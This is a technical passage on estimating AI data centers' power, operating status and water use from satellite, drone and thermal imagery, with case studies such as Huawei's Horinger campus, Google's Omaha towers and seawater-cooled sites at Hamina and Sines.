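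Agreement between methods is less reassuring when they could all share the same error. An owner who expects to install more chips later might oversize the cooling, transformers and generators. Power estimates based on each would then agree, but all would be too high for the computers inside. A chip count from the owner would not have this problem. Epoch AI considers its chip-based estimates more trustworthy than those based on cooling, but chip counts are harder to obtain.

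### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who had earlier estimated the number of large data centers worldwide, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought that the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption were all hard to determine from images.

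The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellite images can't show the chips, but says they can still confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI was more optimistic when it launched its database in November 2025, saying it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining images with permits and hardware specifications.

Heim and Pilz seem to have been too pessimistic about estimating power capacity. The estimate from the chillers at Colossus 2 was within about 20% of the figure derived from SpaceX's filing. Their pessimism about power consumption was justified, though, because an ordinary image doesn't show whether the fans are turning or how fast.

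Their point about chips also still holds. Epoch AI can often make a good guess about the chips, but mainly because it knows who owns the site and what that company has been buying. The guess at Colossus 2 was easy because Musk's company was known to be installing Nvidia's latest chips. An analyst who found an unknown building would not have this information.

The efficiency of a site's chips matters for treaties that would limit computing rather than power. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would prohibit systems above 10²⁰ operations per second. If the limit refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A site would need about 100 MW of IT power to reach it at the efficiency of the first Omaha building, but only 10 MW at the efficiency Epoch AI forecasts for the fifth. An inspector who correctly estimated a site's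 IT power at 30 MW therefore couldn't tell whether it broke the limit without knowing which chips were inside. A limit in megawatts would be easier to check from above, but it would allow more computing each year as chips improved.

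## Telling whether a facility is running

A data center can have all its cooling equipment months before it has any chips to cool. An analyst therefore has to work out separately whether the equipment is in place, whether it is on, and what share of its capacity the site is using (its load). Ordinary images are good evidence of what is in place. Turning fans, water vapor and warm metal can show that equipment is on. Load is much harder to judge, and nobody appears to have published a tested way of measuring it from above.

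### Huawei's Horinger campus

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one campus from cleared land to a working AI data center. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, is building it near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Land clearing began in three zones in October 2023, and all three now have nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, set aside the North Zone because it has far fewer cooling towers, so its buildings are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, Epoch AI dated each building's start from these images:

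| Date | What the images show | Estimated IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 complete; Building 4 complete except for several cooling towers | None |
| June 11, 2025 | Colored artifacts on some of Building 1's fans | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Vapor above some of Building 1's towers; new towers on Building 4, but no vapor, and a crane over the building | 42 MW |
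| May 12, 2026 | Colored artifacts on some of Building 4's fans; cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| June 7, 2026 | Building 2 complete, with construction equipment still around it | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Colored artifacts on some of Building 5's fans | 170 MW |

Building 4 was nearly complete in February 2025, but Epoch AI did not count it as running until almost 15 months later. It could actually have started at any time in the ten weeks before the May image. Part of it may have been running in March, when Epoch AI concluded only that it was not yet at full capacity.

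Cars and cranes are weak clues to whether a facility is running. The Federation of American Scientists points out that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site, and at a new building they could just as easily belong to contractors. A crane shows that some work is unfinished, but an owner can run one hall while builders finish another.

Building 2 has shown no sign of operation. The local government announced that the building passed a completion step around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers, so it estimates a start date of December 22, with a total of 216 MW.

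These power figures are estimates, not measurements of load. Cottier and Bye estimate from the cooling equipment that the four buildings could support 286 MW. Epoch AI multiplies that by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, to get roughly 216 MW. That share might not apply to Huawei's own buildings, and a rack in use can be lightly loaded. The images support the claim that three buildings have started, but the 170 MW figure also depends on a cooling model and an occupancy figure from a document.

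### Turning fans

Most images do not show whether a fan is turning, but some color images do. Many satellites record each color with a separate row of detectors. As the satellite moves, the rows pass over the same spot one after another, so they record the red, green and blue parts of the picture at slightly different moments. Software then lines up the three parts. A roof looks normal because it has not moved, while a turning fan blade appears in a different place in each color, leaving separate red, green and blue copies that Cottier and Bye call "ghosts".

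The delay between colors ranges from about a hundredth of a second to a few tenths, depending on the satellite. That is long enough for a cooling tower fan's blades to move between one color and the next. If a fan 5.5 meters wide turns 150 times a minute, its blade tips move at about 43 meters per second. They travel 43 cm in a hundredth of a second, and the fan makes a quarter turn in a tenth of a second.

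Chiller fans are harder to observe. On most high-resolution satellites, color pixels are about four times as wide as black-and-white ones, and software combines the two to make a sharp color picture. A fan less than a meter wide fits inside one color pixel, so its ghosts blur together. An analyst is therefore unlikely to see ghosts at a site with air-cooled chillers.

The ghosts do not show a fan's speed either. Because the blades look alike, an eight-bladed fan looks the same after every eighth of a turn, so many speeds could produce the same picture.

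A turning fan also doesn't prove that servers are running. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, a few fans on one building have color artifacts, but the site's estimated IT power is still zero. Engineers run fans while testing a new building, often with electric heaters standing in for the servers, and wind can turn a fan that is off. To guard against this at Horinger, Epoch AI also requires that a building look complete. A finished building could still be under test, so the starts of Buildings 4 and 5 could be somewhat later than the table suggests. More images with turning fans would make testing a less likely explanation, since tests end within weeks.

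### Vapor and the weather

The exhaust from a cooling tower is warm and damp, but it forms a visible plume only if droplets condense as it mixes with the outside air. Suppose a tower blows out saturated air at 25 °C on a day at 0 °C and 50% humidity. An equal mixture of exhaust and outside air would be at about 12.5 °C and contain 20% more vapor than air at that temperature can hold, so droplets would form. On a day at 32 °C and 40% humidity, an equal mixture of outside air and saturated exhaust at 29 °C would reach only 68% humidity, so the plume would be invisible even if the tower were working at full capacity.

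Couture, Alvara and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, turned this into rules for the stacks of coal plants with wet pollution controls. They discarded images taken in any of these conditions:

- 32 °C or above, at any humidity
- 24 °C or above, with humidity of 36% or less
- 14 °C or above, with humidity of 26% or less

Data centers' cooling towers probably need colder or damper weather than this to produce a visible plume, because their exhaust is cooler than the gas from such a stack. Exhaust from air-cooled chillers and dry coolers never forms a plume, since they add no water to the air. Automatic cloud filters easily misclassify a large plume as a cloud and may discard images that show a site running. Couture, Alvara and colleagues therefore kept images with up to 20% cloud cover.

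A missing plume is weak evidence that a site is off, unless something nearby shows that a plume could have formed. At Horinger on March 5, vapor was visible above Building 1's towers but not above Building 4's, so the weather alone does not explain the difference. Building 4 could still have been running at a low load, with too little vapor to see.

### Warm and cold equipment

Thermal images can provide evidence in dry weather and at sites without cooling towers. Two of the clearest published examples come from companies that sell this kind of observation.

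In December 2025, SatVu released an image of a large cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. Its HotSat-1 satellite most likely took the image in 2023, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com. SatVu did not name the mine, but Riot Platforms owns one in Rockdale that uses 700 MW. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards appear warmer than their surroundings in the image, and SatVu says this shows clearly which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

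The comparison is reasonable, because the active and dormant parts are in the same image under the same sky. But neither the Space.com article nor Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* includes a record of the mine's power use to check it against. A mine of several hundred megawatts is also an easy target. The images show only how warm the outside of the structure is, so any claim about activity inside is an inference. Payload quotes a SatVu vice president who says they show "what is happening underneath the structure". SatVu expects this business to become a significant source of revenue, so it has a reason to describe the images generously.

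The second example is a building that was listed as operational but had cold cooling units. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight on March 9, 2026, over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, owned by the AI cloud company Nebius. The site is planned to have six units of 50 MW each. Industry data listed two of them as operational, one since October 2025 and the other since February 2026. Ordinary photographs showed that the newer unit was still only steel columns and partial walls. The older one looked finished, with cooling units across its roof, but thermal images showed that they were all uniformly cold.

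This is strong evidence that the older unit was not running anywhere near 50 MW that day, because that much heat leaving through the rooftop units would almost certainly have warmed at least some of them. It is weaker evidence that every server was off, since a small test load might need little or no rooftop cooling. SynMax does not give temperatures or the time of its flight. It also uses the case to advertise its flights, which gives it a commercial incentive to report a finding that contradicts the official start date.

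Independent tests of thermal imaging at data centers are hard to find. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to decide whether a site is operational, but its methodology gives no error rate for these decisions. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research. The closest test, described in *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, was at a nuclear power plant. Researchers at the US government's Savannah River Site compared infrared images of a plume with calculations as one reactor shut down. The plume's highest temperature fell with the reactor's power, as an energy calculation predicted. Thermal images can therefore track load in at least one favorable case, but a reactor of that size sheds over 2,000 MW of heat, far more than most data centers.

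### Why one image does not give the load

The heat that leaves an air-cooled unit depends on two quantities:

Heat = 1.2 kJ/(m³·°C) × airflow × temperature rise of the air

Even a large change in load can be invisible in a thermal image, because the image does not show airflow. A chiller that warms 100 cubic meters of air per second by 10 °C sheds 1.2 MW of heat. If its load halves and its fans slow to half speed, it sheds 0.6 MW, but the air still warms by 10 °C and the fan guards look about as warm as before.

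Operators can save electricity by slowing the fans, because a fan's airflow rises in proportion to its speed but its power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed for about a quarter of the electricity. It can therefore make sense to run all the units slowly rather than half of them at full speed. A site at half load would then have all its fans turning and all its units warm.

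A count of warm units still gives an upper limit on how much heat a site is shedding. If each chiller can remove 1 MW and only five out of ten are warm, the site is probably shedding no more than about 5 MW. If all ten are warm, the load could be anywhere from a small fraction of 10 MW to the full 10 MW. Much of the equipment may be lightly loaded on an ordinary day, because engineers size cooling systems to allow full power even in difficult conditions, as Garrett notes about nuclear plants in *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing*.

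Weather also changes a chiller's surface temperature, which rises on a warmer night and falls in a wind, even at the same load. Cooling towers are even harder to assess, because the temperature in the image may not be the tower's true temperature. In *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009) calculated corrections of about 1 to 9 °C for towers with fans. The water in such a tower may cool by only about 6 °C, so the error in an uncorrected image could be larger than the temperature drop an analyst wants to measure.

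Transformers offer a separate clue, since they carry the site's power whatever cooling it uses. The heat they give off follows a simple formula:

Loss = L₀ + L₁ × (load)²

A transformer gives off heat equal to L₀ + L₁ × load², where L₀ is the loss in the iron core, which is constant whenever the transformer is connected, L₁ is the loss in the windings at full load, and load is a fraction between 0 and 1. If L₁ is five times L₀, a plausible ratio for a large transformer, then a transformer that supplies no power still gives off a sixth of its full-load heat. At half load it gives off 38%. A slightly warm transformer might therefore be connected to an empty building. The oil inside also takes hours to warm or cool, so its temperature reflects the load over the past few hours rather than at the moment of the image.

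### What repeated images add

Several images of the same site reduce this ambiguity, because the equipment stays the same while the load and the weather change. An analyst can compare nights with similar temperature and wind. If five of twenty chillers were warm on a 10 °C night in March and ten were warm on a 10 °C night in October, the load has probably risen, but it may not have doubled, since the operator could have divided the load differently among the chillers.

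A series of images also narrows down the start date, which must fall between the last image in which everything was cold and the first in which something was warm, provided that the cold image was not taken during a pause. The more images show the site cold, the less likely it is that a pause explains them. A site that ran on half of all nights would look idle in a single night image half the time, but it would look idle in all six images from randomly chosen nights only 1.6% of the time.

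Comparing day and night images helps distinguish data centers from other buildings, because office chillers are mostly off at night while a data center's keep running. Night images give the cleaner thermal signal, and daytime color images can show turning fans, so analysts can check one against the other. But factories and cold stores may also run all night, so constant cooling alone does not identify a data center.

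At sites that burn gas to generate their own power, nitrogen oxides from the turbines are another sign that the facility is running. TEMPO, an instrument in a fixed position above North America, measures nitrogen dioxide every hour in daylight. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) compares TEMPO data from the months before and after the power plant for Colossus 2 started, and finds a strong local increase in nitrogen dioxide. To follow the plant over time, the researchers rotated the hourly images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged them over two weeks to make the plume clearer. They estimated emissions from the amount of nitrogen dioxide crossing a line downwind, and calibrated the method with stack measurements from seven US power plants.

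The result is a record of activity at two-week intervals, which a few thermal images could not provide. It tracks power use only indirectly, because emissions per megawatt-hour depend on the turbines and their pollution controls. An owner could halve the signal by installing better filters, without switching off any servers. The method also cannot detect electricity drawn from the grid.

### What power plants suggest about accuracy

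The best accuracy figures come from research on power plants, where researchers can compare images with hourly records of output. Couture, Alvara and colleagues trained software to recognize vapor plumes in satellite images for Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions. The software first classified each plant as on (running above 5% of capacity) or off, then estimated its capacity factor, or output as a fraction of the maximum.

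For plants with the large curved cooling towers associated with nuclear power, the on/off test scored 0.93 to 0.96 with Sentinel-2 and PlanetScope images. A perfect score is 1, and a program that always output "on" would score 0.5. With the same satellites, the score fell to between 0.74 and 0.78 at plants that did not meet the stricter conditions for the training set. These included smaller plants and plants with mixed cooling types, which are closer to what an analyst would find at a data center.

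Estimates of output were less accurate. From one image of a plant with large towers, the typical error in capacity factor was 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.34 from always guessing the average. Combining images to estimate a 30-day average reduced the error only to about 0.15 to 0.20 in most tests. If the errors had been random, averaging even nine images would have cut them to about 0.07. Much of the error must therefore be specific to each plant, and more images of the same kind would not remove it. One likely source is that the satellites all pass in the morning and miss what a plant does at night.

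An outside check found the same pattern. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compared annual estimates for 65 US plants with a separate dataset built largely from official monitoring. The average difference was only −1.1% because high and low errors nearly canceled out, but the standard deviation was 46.4%, and just 43% of the plants were within 20%. This is fine for estimating a country's total but much less useful for inspecting one site. Because the study compared carbon dioxide rather than electricity, some of the error comes from assumptions about fuel.

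Data centers would probably be harder. A 500 MW coal plant, the smallest size in the training set, sheds roughly 600 to 700 MW of heat through its cooling system, often from one or two huge towers. A data center's towers are smaller and use fans. *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet* (Couture, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) found that plants with fan-driven towers were a problem because their vapor can disperse quickly. Even among power plants, only 4% have towers or stacks that suit the method (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025, *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*).

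Sobecki and colleagues at Savannah River National Laboratory got a much better result for fan-driven towers in *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions* (2023). They estimated heat output from images of the plume, with an average error of 6 to 12%, depending on the weather data. Many data centers use this type of tower, so the method is worth testing at one with a metered supply. It needs a visible plume, so it would not work on hot, dry days or at sites with dry cooling.

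If an AI data center is known to be working normally, assuming a typical load is probably more accurate for now than inferring the load from vapor. Working AI sites average about 60–80% of their maximum power, so a guess of 70% would usually be within 10 percentage points, while the plume software was typically off by 15 to 20. The site's capacity is also uncertain. If an analyst estimates it at 100 MW from the cooling equipment, a plausible range is 71 to 140 MW, which puts average use at roughly 43 to 112 MW.

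## Estimating water use

An image can show whether a site has cooling towers, and an analyst can combine the towers' capacity with an estimate of the load to calculate how much water they evaporate. Some of the water supply equipment may also be visible, but an image doesn't show how much water flows through a pipe.

### Tanks, ponds and pipelines

Water infrastructure is less informative than power lines in overhead imagery. Municipal systems supply 97% of the water that US data centers use, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), and it usually arrives through a buried pipe that is hard to detect. A few sites have their own supply. Google's campus in Berkeley County, South Carolina, has a permit for up to 549 million gallons of groundwater a year, according to the trade publication DCD. Wellheads are small and easy to miss, but an intake on a river or lake is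 easier to find because it usually has a pump house at the water's edge.

Storage tanks are often visible, but their purpose may be unclear. A photograph on Google's data center website shows large tanks near the cooling towers at its site in St. Ghislain, Belgium. Some tanks hold water that operators chill in advance to reduce their peak power demand (Masanet 2026, *Estimating data center water use*). These tanks are part of a closed loop and don't indicate heavy water use. Others may hold water for fighting fires. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, describe a data center whose owner requested 1.2 million gallons of water a day and, when asked why, said it was for fire suppression. Ponds are just as ambiguous, since many only collect rainwater from roofs and parking lots.

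Treatment plants and large pipelines are easy to see during construction, but they often serve many customers. Han and colleagues describe an Indiana project that will supply another 25 million gallons a day to a development district, where one data center has an allocation of 8 million. Someone watching the construction could tell that the district expected its customers to use a lot of water, but not how much each would use.

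### From heat to water

At the temperatures inside a cooling tower, evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules (MJ). One megawatt is one megajoule per second, so:

1 MJ/s ÷ 2.45 MJ/kg ≈ 0.41 kg/s ≈ 1.5 m³ per hour

Removing one megawatt of heat entirely by evaporation uses about 35 m³ of water a day, or 1.47 liters per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of heat.

The tower also needs water for another reason. Evaporation leaves salts behind, and if they build up they form scale and corrode the metal. Operators therefore drain some of the salty water, called blowdown, and replace it with fresh water. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10* gives the balance:

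Make-up water = evaporation + blowdown + drift

Drift is the small amount that escapes as droplets. An analyst can ignore it and work out the rest from C, the number of times more concentrated the salts are in the tower than in the fresh water. When the salt level is steady, as much salt leaves in the blowdown as enters in the make-up water, so make-up = C × blowdown. *UFC 3-240-13FN* (2005), a US military engineering manual, combines the two equations to find the blowdown, and the make-up water follows:

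Blowdown = evaporation ÷ (C − 1)

Make-up water = evaporation × C ÷ (C − 1)

The Department of Energy says many towers run at a C of two to four, and that six or more may be possible. Raising C from three to six reduces make-up water by 20%. The department says it also halves blowdown, but the formula and a University of Illinois table both give a 60% reduction.

### Withdrawal, consumption and the source of the water

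A tower withdraws roughly its make-up water and consumes the part that evaporates, because blowdown usually goes to a sewer and then a treatment plant. The share of withdrawn water that it consumes is therefore (C − 1) ÷ C. Han and colleagues estimate that US data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, which corresponds to a C of four. Other customers of public water systems consume about 12%. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, withdrew 532 million gallons in 2024 and consumed 416.9 million, according to Government Technology. That is 78%, or a C of about 4.6 if nearly all the water went to the towers.

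Confusing the two quantities can easily produce an error of a quarter or more. Companies also differ in what they report. Google publishes both figures for its Nebraska sites, while Meta publishes only withdrawal, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water*. Masanet also distinguishes between the water a utility takes from a river and the water that reaches the data center, since pipes leak.

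Images reveal neither the blowdown nor whether a tower uses drinking water or reclaimed wastewater. The source matters to neighbors who share the supply. Google says it chooses air cooling or recycled water where a local water source is at high risk. Han and colleagues found that about 94% of one large cloud company's US supply was drinking water, while two companies that rent out data center space worldwide reported about 58% and 63%. A wastewater plant next door makes reclaimed water more likely, but an analyst would need a contract or a utility record to confirm it.

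### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

Google's seven cooling towers in Omaha, which can shed about 210 MW, make a good example. At full load, with evaporation removing all the heat, they would evaporate about 7,400 m³ a day, or 2 million gallons. The water they withdraw depends on C:

| C | Make-up water per day | Blowdown per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,800 m³ | 7,400 m³ |
| 3 | 11,100 m³ | 3,700 m³ |
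| 4 | 9,900 m³ | 2,500 m³ |
| 6 | 8,900 m³ | 1,500 m³ |

These figures vary with the weather because a tower normally sheds some of its heat by warming the air directly, which evaporates no water. On a day at 0 °C and 50% humidity, a tower that blows out saturated air at 25 °C sheds nearly 40% of its heat this way, and evaporation from the seven towers would fall to about 4,600 m³. On a day at 35 °C and 30% humidity, with exhaust at 29 °C, the water absorbs heat from the incoming air as well as from the computers, and evaporation could exceed 7,400 m³ by around 15%. So 7,400 m³ is a sound upper limit for an average day over the year, but not for the hottest afternoons.

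Load usually matters more than weather, because the building's estimated IT power is only 79 MW and the computers rarely use all of it.

### Checking the estimate against Google's figures

Google publishes its water use, which allows a rough test. Its sites in Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln together consumed 732.1 million gallons in 2025, according to Flatwater Free Press. Two buildings in Omaha were open all year. If both have the same set of towers, running the towers at full capacity all year would have evaporated about 1,430 million gallons. This upper limit for Omaha alone is nearly twice what all three sites consumed.

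Omaha's actual share must have been smaller. If Papillion consumed as much in 2025 as in 2024, about 315 million gallons would be left for Omaha and Lincoln together, or 22% of the limit.

More realistic assumptions give a much closer estimate. The two Omaha buildings have 158 MW of IT capacity, so at 70% use, which is typical of AI sites, they would draw about 111 MW. Multiplying that by 1.09, Google's average PUE for 2025 according to Epoch AI, gives about 121 MW of heat. If evaporation removed 80% of that heat over the year, the buildings would have consumed about 330 million gallons of water.

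The 80% is an assumption, but it has some support. Han and colleagues cite a large company that rents out data center space and reports using 1.55 liters of water per kWh of IT electricity at its evaporatively cooled sites. At a PUE of 1.4, which is typical for such companies, the heat could evaporate at most about 2.06 liters per kWh, so the reported use is 75% of the maximum.

The close match between 330 and 315 million gallons is partly luck. Google's total for Nebraska rose from 134.7 million gallons in 2023 to 732.1 million in 2025, so Papillion's use may well have changed too, and Lincoln's share is unknown. The estimate ranges from about 280 million gallons at 60% load to 375 million at 80%. The buildings may also hold ordinary servers that Epoch AI doesn't count. The test still shows that estimating from tower capacity alone gives a figure several times too high, and that most of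 the gap comes from unused capacity.

Researchers who lack images use a similar calculation. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates cooling water for 472 large US sites by multiplying their electricity use by liters per kWh. The result depends heavily on the multiplier. Masanet found that published studies assume US averages for 2030 ranging from 0.22 to 2.5 liters per kWh of IT electricity. Combined with different forecasts of electricity use, these assumptions produce estimates of water consumption that differ by a factor of about 24.

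The higher multiplier is hard to believe. It assumes a PUE of 1.75, and at that PUE the heat could evaporate at most about 2.6 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. For the multiplier to be right, nearly every data center in the country would have to shed almost all its heat by evaporation, all year round. Images alone can't determine the national average, but they can show which sites have no cooling towers, and a high multiplier is clearly wrong for those sites.

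### The move to dry and closed-loop cooling

Many new AI data centers evaporate little or no water. Microsoft's chief executive said in June 2026 that the company's new ones use about as much water in a year as a restaurant (Uko 2026, *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually*). Critics replied that this does nothing about the company's more than 500 existing data centers. Nvidia said that cooling its Rubin chips with liquid at 45 °C had eliminated "pretty much all water usage" (Hale 2026, *Nvidia’s direct-to-chip liquid cooling is a sustainability and a performance win*). In October, it said its reference design for Vera Rubin data centers would save water and energy (DCD, *Nvidia launches DSX POD*).

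Nvidia's claim is plausible in most climates. By Masanet's rule of thumb, dry coolers can supply liquid at 45 °C until the outside air reaches 40 °C. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop of a data center with 100 MW of IT power takes 468,000 to 1.5 million liters to fill. Removing 100 MW of heat by evaporation would use that much water in three to ten hours.

However, the owner of a data center decides how to cool it, and a chip maker can only say what its hardware allows. Google's water consumption rose 34% in 2025, to 10.9 billion gallons, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI data centers are less thirsty now, tech giants say* (2026) reports that the consultancy Rystad Energy estimates data centers worldwide consumed 222 billion liters for cooling in 2025, and could consume 644 billion by 2030 without measures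 to reduce it. Evaporative cooling is therefore still growing, even though some of the newest sites avoid it.

A data center with "closed-loop" cooling may still evaporate water. The term often describes only the liquid that passes through the servers, which may give its heat to an ordinary cooling tower outside. Masanet also describes closed-circuit cooling towers, in which the coolant stays inside pipes while water sprayed over the pipes evaporates. Han and colleagues cite a new data center that recirculates its cooling liquid but has secured 8 million gallons of water a day for the hottest weather.

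Dry coolers that spray water only in hot weather are especially easy to misjudge. They may evaporate water for 5–15% of the year, so their annual total is low, but their peak daily use can be high. For cooling towers, Han and colleagues estimate that peak daily use is 2 to 2.5 times the average. For dry coolers with sprays, they estimate about 6.5 times at one company's sites in Iowa, and plans for a site in Wisconsin allow for more than 30 times. An analyst who saw the sprays running in July and assumed they ran all year would greatly overestimate the annual total.

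Most data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, use dry cooling. Those served by the local utility withdrew 10.9 million gallons of water on their peak day in 2024, according to Han and colleagues, or about 2,700 gallons per megawatt of IT power. Removing a megawatt of heat by evaporation takes about 9,300 gallons a day, so less than a third of the heat could have left by evaporation even on the peak day.

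Water use is becoming a weaker sign of how much computing a data center does. Han and colleagues found that water consumption at five large cloud companies in 2024 ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 liters per kWh of IT electricity, a nearly 14-fold difference. Meta's site in Sarpy County, Nebraska, has 4 million square feet of floor space but withdrew no more than 37.5 million gallons in any year from 2020 to 2024. Google withdrew about 14 times that amount at Papillion in 2024.

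Dry cooling makes a site easier to see because it needs far more fans to remove the same heat. If all 172 of the large fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site serve its first building, each handles about 2 MW of IT power, while each fan on Google's cooling towers in Omaha can shed about 15 MW of heat. An owner who wants to hide a data center can avoid either a large water supply or a large area of fans, but avoiding both is hard without a river or lake to absorb the heat or a customer to use it.

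Dry cooling also moves some of the water use elsewhere. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (2026) models the power plants that respond when a data center adds demand. Air cooling nearly halves total water consumption compared with evaporative cooling, but it raises consumption at power plants by about a third because it needs more electricity. Images of the data center don't show the water used at power plants, which can't be traced to a particular customer even with images of the plants.

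### Measuring evaporation and reservoirs from orbit

The usual method for estimating evaporation from farmland by satellite doesn't work for cooling towers. It estimates the energy used in evaporation by subtracting the heat that goes into the ground and the air from the energy supplied by the sun. Most of the energy that evaporates water in a cooling tower comes from electricity, which the calculation leaves out. The towers' small area is also a problem. A law professor quoted by Flatwater Free Press compared Google's water consumption in Nebraska in 2025 with the irrigation of 2,500 to 3,500 acres of corn. That much corn covers 10 to 14 km², or at least 11,000 Landsat pixels on the usual 30-meter grid, while one building's towers would fill only a few.

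Looking for extra water vapor in the air would be no better. At full load, the seven towers in Omaha would release about 86 kilograms of vapor per second. The air above each square meter of ground commonly holds about 20 kilograms of vapor, so a wind of 5 meters per second carries about 100,000 kilograms per second across a line 1 km long. The towers would add less than 0.1%, far too little to distinguish from natural variation.

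Reservoir levels are useful only in unusual cases. Withdrawing 9,900 m³ a day would lower a 10 km² reservoir by about 1 mm a day, while evaporation might lower it by 5 mm on a summer day. Satellites typically measure lake levels to within several centimeters at best, and rain, rivers and other users also change the level. If nobody refilled it, a 10-hectare pond that served only the data center would fall by about 10 cm a day, which would soon expose its banks.

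A large data center may not stand out even in a city's total water use. Google's three Nebraska sites together consumed about 2 million gallons a day in 2025, while Omaha's water utility supplies 98 million on an average day. A data center's share of water use is much larger in a small town. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of 16,000 people, consumed 355 million gallons in 2021, about a quarter of the city's total, according to Fortune (2026). The figure came from city records, after Google had paid for a lawsuit to keep a newspaper from getting them. Nebraska passed a law in 2026 that requires data centers to report their annual water use to the state.

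## Heat released into rivers, lakes and the sea

A data center beside a river, a lake or the sea can use once-through cooling, and then it needs neither cooling towers nor large outdoor fans. The flow of water it needs depends on how much heat it sheds and how much the water warms:

Flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of fresh water absorbs 4.18 MJ for each degree it warms. A site that sheds 200 MW and warms the water by 10 °C therefore needs:

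200 MJ/s ÷ (4.18 MJ/(m³·°C) × 10 °C) ≈ 4.8 m³/s

That is more than 400,000 m³ a day. Seawater absorbs slightly less heat per cubic meter, so a coastal site needs about 4.9 m³ a second.

Few small rivers could supply enough cooling water to carry away 200 MW of heat. Once fully mixed, that heat would warm a river carrying 10 m³ a second by nearly 5 °C, which would be easy to detect. It would warm a river carrying 1,000 m³ a second by only 0.05 °C.

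### What remains on the shore

A site with once-through cooling lacks the features that analysts usually look for. A 200 MW site with dry cooling like that at Microsoft's Fairwater site, where each fan handles about 2 MW, would need around 100 fans, each 6 meters wide. With once-through cooling, the same site would need an intake with debris screens, a pump house and an outfall. A single buried pipe 1.75 meters wide could carry the whole flow at 2 meters per second.

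Intakes and pump houses are also common at power stations, paper mills and refineries, and the two best-documented seawater-cooled data centers both reuse old ones. Google's data center at Hamina, Finland, occupies a former paper mill, and from above its intakes and pump houses would do little to distinguish it from a paper mill. DatacenterDynamics' *Google's Finland data center pioneers new seawater cooling* describes how engineers sent robots with cameras through the mill's old water tunnel before reusing it. Vuorela's (2023) environmental assessment plan for the site, *Ympäristövaikutusten arviointi*, places one pump house in the basement of the mill's power station, with intake pipes that run about 130 meters out to sea. A second pump house has intake pipes that run 270 meters.

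The campus at Sines, Portugal, which the company Start Campus is building, uses the intake and outfall channels of a coal power plant that closed in 2021. These figures show the size of the flows, with heat or temperature rise calculated from the formula where the sources don't give it:

| Site | Seawater flow | Heat | Temperature rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamina, annual permit limits | 2.5 m³/s on average | 70 MW on average | About 7 °C |
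| Sines, first building as planned | 0.25 m³/s | 14 MW | About 14 °C |
| Sines, maximum discharge assessed in 2024 | 16.85 m³/s | About 590 MW | 8.5 °C |

The Hamina permit allows the site to use 80 million m³ of seawater and release 2,200 terajoules of heat into the sea each year. Google's subsidiary kept the capacity of its cooling equipment confidential in the assessment. The heat limit doesn't cap the site's power, because only the two buildings in the old mill use once-through cooling. Vuorela reports that buildings 3 to 6 have cooling towers supplied with seawater, so an analyst who estimated Hamina's power from its towers would leave out the first two buildings. Google said in September 2026 that it also supplies some of the site's heat to local homes and businesses.

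At Sines, the discharge gives a good estimate of the planned power. *Parecer da Comissão de Avaliação* (2024), an opinion led by Portugal's environment agency (Agência Portuguesa do Ambiente), describes an expansion from 29 MW of IT power to 495 MW. With the intended PUE of 1.1, the campus would produce about 545 MW of heat, close to the 590 MW the discharge could carry. Start Campus now plans 1.2 GW, roughly twice as much. ITdaily's *Sea cooling in a closed circuit* gives a planned flow of 25 m³ a second, and the water would have to warm by about 12 °C to carry 1.2 GW of heat.

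The first building at Sines is easy to recognize from above because it has ordinary outdoor cooling equipment as well as a seawater system. That equipment cooled the building while workers connected the seawater system, and it remains as a backup, according to Techzine's *Start Campus and Schneider Electric build a sustainable 1.2GW data center*. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) lists cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, but not seawater cooling, and estimates 33 MW of IT power partly from that equipment. An owner who wanted to hide a site could leave out the backup, but a pump failure would then soon stop the computers, since emergency water tanks like those at Sines last only an hour.

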